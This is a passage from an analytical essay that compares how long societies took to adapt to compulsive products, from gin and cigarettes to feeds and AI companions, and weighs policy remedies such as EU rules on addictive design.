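| Whiskey, US | 1780s | about 1800 | 1785 | 1838 | about 1830 | early 1830s |
| Opium smoking, China | 17th century | mid-19th century | by 1729 | 1729 | about 1906 | early 1950s |
| Mechanical slot machines, US | 1890s | 1900s | 1900s | 1909 | 1930s or 1940s | after 1951 |
| Cigarettes, US | 1884 | about 1917 | 1884 | 1893 | 1963 | 1973 |
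| Computerised slot machines, US | 1976 | early 1990s | mid-1990s | 1989 | not yet clear | |
| Betting terminals, Britain | about 2000 | mid-2000s | by about 2008 | 2007 | 2010s | 2019 |
| Infinite-scroll feeds | 2006 | about 2012 | 2017 | 2022 | | |
| Youth vaping, US | about 2007 | about 2014 | 2013 | 2016 | 2019 | 2020 |
| AI companions | 2014 | about 2024 | 2023 | 2025 | | |
| AI-generated video feeds | 2025 | 2025 | 2025 | | | |

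The time to the first rule and the time to lasting decline tell different stories, so it helps to separate them:

| | Mass use to first rule | Mass use to lasting decline |
|---|---|---|
| Gin | under 10 years | about 30 years |
| Whiskey | about 38 years | about 30 years |
| Opium smoking | rule came over a century earlier | about 100 years |
| Mechanical slot machines | under 10 years | 40 to 50 years |
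| Cigarettes | rule came 24 years earlier | about 56 years |
| Computerised slot machines | rule came slightly earlier | over 30 years so far |
| Betting terminals | about 2 years | about 14 years |
| Infinite-scroll feeds | about 10 years | 14 years so far |
| Youth vaping | about 2 years | about 6 years |
| AI companions | about 1 year | 2 years so far |

Governments don't seem to have become much quicker to pass a first rule on a new product. Since the 1880s, the first rule on each product has come 7 to 19 years after it was first sold, with no obvious trend. It took 9 years for the cigarette and 11 for the AI companion.

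The time to lasting decline does look shorter in recent cases. Youth vaping took about 6 years and the betting terminals about 14, compared with 30 to 100 for the five oldest products. Part of this difference is an illusion, because a product that came into mass use in 2005 can only show a lasting decline today if the decline began within 21 years. A fairer comparison is to count the products that began a lasting decline within about 14 years of mass use. None of the five oldest did. Of the four that reached mass use between 1990 and 2014, the terminals and youth vaping did, but computerised slot machines and feeds did not.

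That is some evidence of faster adaptation, but it comes from four cases, and the two successes were limited to a single type of game in British betting shops and one way of taking nicotine among American high school students. In both cases, a regulator already oversaw an older product that worked in much the same way. The lag may therefore have shortened only for variations on familiar products. The vaping figures also run only to 2024, so it is too early to tell whether the decline will last.

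The dates are not enough to show whether the number of untamed products is growing. The table lists two in the United States in 1925 (slot machines and cigarettes), none in 1975, and three today (computerised slot machines, feeds and AI companions). But it omits cocaine, which was spreading in 1975, and most other drugs, and it splits recent products more finely than old ones. A proper count would need a list of compulsive technologies drawn up by someone who didn't know how each one turned out.

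### Can companies still make products more compulsive?

One critic of Graham's essay replies that making things more addictive is probably getting harder. People worked out long ago how to turn opium into heroin, and now that the easy improvements have been made, further ones take more effort. Similarly, it now takes many more researchers to make a new scientific discovery. If the difficulty grows as fast as the technology, products won't become more compulsive any faster than they used to.

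The history of slot machines is a reason to doubt that the easy gains are gone for good. Manufacturers had been refining mechanical machines for about eighty years when computers gave them new control over odds and speed, so a product that looks finished can still improve sharply with a new technology.

AI could be a technology of that kind, because it can fit a product to one person. Mishra (2025), in *Irresistible by Design*, argues that AI companions exploit the weaknesses Tinbergen identified "with unprecedented precision", since they respond to each user in real time and can learn which conversational patterns bring that user back. Companions could plausibly develop this way, but there is little evidence that they already have. Chai trained its chatbot on what kept users in general talking. Kirk and colleagues found that people were most engaged by a moderately warm model, which suggests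 that adding warmth increases engagement only up to a point.

Products can probably still be made more compulsive, though more of the gain may come from tailoring them to each person than from making one version stronger. Tailoring would matter most for people who aren't hooked by existing products. Someone who finds slot machines dull and TikTok irritating might still be unable to give up an AI companion tailored to their obsession with medieval history.

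### Does AI shorten the time between products?

People who believe that everything now spreads faster often point to a chart of how quickly American households took up new inventions over the past century. The lines for recent products are steeper. *The Illusion of Acceleration*, a 2024 essay on the blog Reaction Wheel, argues that the chart is accurate but misleading. The personal computer, for example, spread more slowly than radio or television:

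| | From 10% to 25% of households | From 25% to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | 6 years | 6 years |
| Television | 4 years | 5 years |
| Personal computer | 9 years | 15 years |

The essay's explanation is that technologies come in waves. The first electrical goods spread slowly because few homes had electricity and engineers were still arguing about which kind of current to use. Later ones needed only a socket. The personal computer also spread slowly because it came at the start of the next wave. ChatGPT came much later in that wave, when people were used to typing into a text box, and it was free to try. Its rapid spread partly reflects how familiar computers and phones have become.

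Fast adoption is also a poor guide to whether a product will last. About a third of American households had an electric knife within seven years of its invention. The electric blender took three times as long to reach that share, but far more homes have a blender today. OpenAI's short-lived Sora app may have followed the same pattern as the electric knife.

These are good reasons not to infer much from how fast ChatGPT spread. But the premise is about how often new products arrive, not how fast each one spreads. If every product reached mass use ten years sooner, the gaps between products would stay the same, though people would have less warning before each one.

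A better argument that compulsive products will arrive more often is that AI may speed up research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Global research effort has been growing by less than 5 percent a year. They estimate that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by humans. Once AI contributes about as much as humans do, overall research effort would grow far faster than it ever has. With a tenfold speed-up, a new compulsive product would arrive every two years instead of every 20, as in the arithmetic above.

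MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the speed-up to be uneven. Mathematics and computer science would move fastest, and fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, would gain less. Feeds and chatbots have features of both groups. They are software, so a company can change one in an afternoon and try it on a million people by the evening. But it can't find out that quickly whether those people will still be coming back in six months. Learning what creates lasting attachment requires observing people over time, which puts some limit on how quickly AI can improve the product.

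The premise also depends on what counts as a new product. For this argument, a product is new only if existing customs and laws don't work on it. AI tools let one person make dozens of videos or simple games in a week, but a thousand similar puzzle games need only one set of customs. By this standard, AI has so far added one compulsive technology, the AI companion, and possibly a second, the generated video feed. One or two cases are too few to estimate a rate, so the case for this premise rests mainly on the forecast about research.

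### Does adaptation have a minimum length?

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if everything sped up equally, the same history would simply happen faster. But people can't think or learn ten times as fast, and many institutions keep to fixed schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this "asymmetric acceleration". To illustrate it, they imagine the past century with all the same inventions but with everybody awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have had about a tenth of the time to decide what to do about the atomic bomb, television and the internet.

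One of their examples of a fixed schedule comes from the pandemic. A committee of the FDA, the American medicines regulator, met to consider the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. Officials were trying to hurry in an emergency, but the agency has to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings, which may partly explain the delay.

Laws on addictive design have taken much longer. The EU's present law on unfair commercial practices dates from 2005, and the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes it as predating the "data and attention economy". The European Parliament called for legislation against addictive design in December 2023. The Commission published its proposal almost three years later, and AI companions came into mass use in the meantime. Even if the EU had adopted the proposal on the day it appeared, the rules would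 not have applied for another year, about four years after Parliament's call.

Other parts of the lag come from the time harm takes to develop rather than from procedure. Lung cancer took about 25 years to follow the spread of cigarettes, and more computing power would not have made smokers fall ill sooner. It also takes years for a light user to become a heavy one whose example puts other people off.

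AI may help with the parts of adaptation that depend on information. A regulator could use it to search millions of conversations for replies that make users feel guilty about leaving. An assistant could filter someone's feed, or end a session at a time the user chose that morning. Some people would want this, as the time limits in the *Digital Addiction* experiment showed. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that very capable AI advisers might help significantly, but they still expect human thinking and official timetables to delay decisions.

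The AI researcher Richard Ngo was less hopeful in a 2018 blog post, *The age of superstimuli*. He thought a technological solution to addiction might arrive eventually, but "defense has been lagging far behind offense". One reason to expect this to continue is that a company can make a lot of money from heavy use and very little from moderation. A company that also sells an AI companion could have a conflict of interest when designing its assistant.

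There is probably a minimum time that societies need to adapt, but nobody knows how long it is. Youth vaping suggests it could be as short as a few years when regulators and surveys are already in place and the harm is visible. For a product that harms people slowly, it could be decades. The whole argument depends on this number. If a new product arrives every two years, a lag of 6 years leaves a society with three products it hasn't adapted to, and a lag of 25 years leaves it with more than twelve.

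### Do customs and laws carry over?

Some customs already cover products that don't exist yet. A family that bans phones at dinner has also banned next year's phone apps. But such customs depend on the device. Graham noticed in 2010 that people liked the iPad because it let them bring the internet into situations where a laptop would have been too conspicuous, and he compared it to a hip flask. An AI companion that speaks through an earphone would get around the dinner rule in the same way.

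Laws can also cover a whole class of products, and the proposed Digital Fairness Act is the most ambitious attempt so far. It would let users switch off any feature that a company designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably have foreseen would encourage it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). The law would therefore cover a new app with streaks from its first day, even if nobody had heard of that kind of app when the law passed.

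The draft also provides for redesign, which has restarted the lag for gambling machines more than once. The Commission could update the provisions on manipulative and addictive design without a new act of parliament. A separate article bans any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new rules. Sibony and colleagues welcome the updating power but think it is too narrow, because it covers only digital practices and not the rest of the blacklist.

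Age limits also carry over to new networks. The EU's proposed KIDS Act would stop under-13s from opening accounts on any social network (LaCasse, *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*), so it would cover one founded in 2030 without further debate. Australia's experience suggests that many children would get onto the networks anyway.

The main objection to laws of this kind is that "addictive design" is too vague a category. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, calls it a "made-up category" and points out that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder (ITIF, 2026). It argues that the Commission confuses addiction with attention, and that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use might apply equally to books and television.

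The point about diagnosis is correct but doesn't settle much, because a product can keep people longer than they want without giving them a disorder. The worry about books is more serious, because a British law of 1790 against products that encouraged excessive use would very likely have covered novels. The word "excessive" would let officials decide how much is too much, whereas a test based on evidence that users themselves want to cut down would separate most novels from most feeds. The Commission's approach also limits the damage from a mistake. If the Commission wrongly classed a harmless feature as addictive, people who liked the feature could leave it on.

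Ngo doubted that such laws could work. "Banning addictive substances has been hard enough", he wrote, and banning addictive algorithms "will be nigh-impossible". He also thought that technological progress would make it easier to get around both self-control and regulation. He is right that anyone can copy software, and a determined user could run a companion on a home computer where no inspector would see it. But a few large companies run most of the feeds people use, and courts can fine those companies. A recommender also depends on a constant supply of new videos and on data from millions of viewers, which would be hard to reproduce in secret. Regulators have less reason to be confident about companions, which need only one user.

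Ngo's comparison with drugs is also about bans, but a society can tame a product without banning it. Norway still has gambling machines, but they stop when a player reaches the loss limit. A legislature could similarly leave recommendation algorithms legal but restrict how they use autoplay or notifications.

The premise therefore seems too strong. Customs and laws carry over when the new product resembles an old one, or when the law covers a feature that both share, but they carry over badly to new kinds of product. That is why legislators have had to write new rules for AI companions. If AI mostly produces variations on existing products, the argument is much weaker.

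### Products compete for the same hours

The conclusion is about how many untamed products there are, not how much harm they do. People have limited free time. If someone spends an hour with an AI companion that they would otherwise have spent on TikTok, they have one more compulsive product in their life but lose no more time to such products. Whether they are worse off depends on which product does more harm per hour.

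This objection is strongest for screens. Cigarettes and vapes take up hardly any time, because people can use them while doing something else, and gamblers usually run out of money before they run out of time. Competition could also make each product worse, because a company losing users to a rival's AI companion has more reason to add streaks and notifications.

More products also make it more likely that one will catch a given person. Suppose each product catches 5 percent of the population, independently of the others. Three products would then catch about 14 percent of people, and eight would catch about 34 percent. In reality, the same people are often vulnerable to several products, so the increase would be smaller. If every product caught the same 5 percent, extra products would catch nobody new.

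A better measure would be the total time and money that people spend on all these products beyond what they want to spend. Economists have estimated this for social media. Repeating such a study every few years, with AI companions included, would test the argument more directly than counting products. The number of products that societies have not yet adapted to would still matter to governments, because each product needs its own research, hearings and rules.

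### Remedies, by the premise they attack

| Remedy | Premise it attacks | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | AI shortens the time between products | Dependence may take months to appear |
| Default limits on features | Companies can make products more compulsive | Companies lose revenue and resist |
| Access to company data | Adaptation has a minimum length | Evidence doesn't oblige anyone to act |
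| Rules for whole classes of design | Customs and laws don't carry over | Broad definitions may catch harmless products |
| General suspicion of new products | Customs and laws don't carry over | People miss good products and bear the cost alone |

Under the proposed KIDS Act, companies whose companions or chatbots are open to minors would have to assess the risks before release, and all but the smallest would have to keep monitoring afterwards. A month-long experiment like the one by Kirk and colleagues can catch effects that a single conversation misses, but it can't show what happens after a year. Roeingh also notes that the relevant article doesn't expressly address how companies train their models, although much of the flattering behaviour comes from training.

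Testing would help only if some products failed, or if companies changed their products to pass. Delay alone wouldn't reduce the number of new products. If every product came out a month later, just as many would arrive each year.

Default limits make each product weaker from the start. Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that under EU guidelines from July 2025, platforms may protect minors by making their accounts private by default. The Digital Fairness Act would also turn off virtual currencies in games by default for minors. The Commission rejected the same approach for adults' feeds. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that 58 percent of those who supported EU action in the Commission's consultation wanted such features to stay off unless the user chose them. People who answer consultations aren't typical, but the preference is sensible.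 She fears that companies will make off switches as tiresome as they made cookie banners, and that people will again blame the law. A default would avoid this because the user wouldn't have to do anything.

Researchers could discover harm sooner if they had access to company data. Companies hold most of the information on how people use their products, so outside researchers often depend on surveys. Orben and J. Nathan Matias call the result a "failing cycle", according to *Harmful effects of digital tech* from St John's College, Cambridge. They propose a standard of "minimum viable evidence". As the University of Cambridge describes it, governments would need less evidence before trying a remedy if a company obstructed independent research and kept its own safety tests secret. Orben and Matias also suggest that an independent body rank products by potential harm, as chemists do with chemicals,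 to encourage companies to develop safer products.

Under this standard, companies would no longer benefit from hiding evidence. Tobacco companies delayed restrictions for years by insisting that the evidence was incomplete, but under a rule like this one, hiding their own research would have brought restrictions sooner. Governments would risk acting on false alarms more often, although a trial of a remedy is easier to reverse than a permanent ban. Better data also wouldn't settle every disagreement. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) point out in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* that the professional science organisations that have examined social media and adolescent mental health reached different conclusions and recommended different policies.

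General suspicion is the only one of these remedies that a person can adopt without waiting for a government. Graham thought it would become more reasonable to "suspect everything new", and in 2010 he was avoiding the iPhone and taking long hikes to get away from the internet. But existing products change too, so someone who decided in 2006 that Facebook was harmless would have had to reassess it after each redesign.

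Suspicion also works partly because other people take the risk first. A person who waits three years before trying a new product learns from those who didn't wait, whom Graham compares to canaries in a coal mine. If everyone waited, nobody would learn anything. In a collective trap, waiting also harms the cautious, whatever the product's quality. A teenager who waits three years to join what all her friends are using is left out for most of secondary school.

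In a footnote, Graham considers whether a society could "mass produce" customs instead of leaving each person to work them out. He suspects that evangelical Christianity grew in the United States partly as a reaction to drugs, but he dislikes that remedy because people who accept a whole package of prohibitions may end up rejecting science too. Smartphone pledges are a more modest way to deliberately create customs, because families can sign one without agreeing on anything else.

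By rough arithmetic, halving the lag would cut the number of untamed products from 7.5 to 3.75. A law on addictive design that dealt with half of all new products on arrival would do the same, and both together would leave fewer than two. Default limits wouldn't necessarily change the count, since a feed with autoplay turned off could still be compulsive. But they might prevent more harm than the other measures, because they would take effect while people were still waiting for the evidence.
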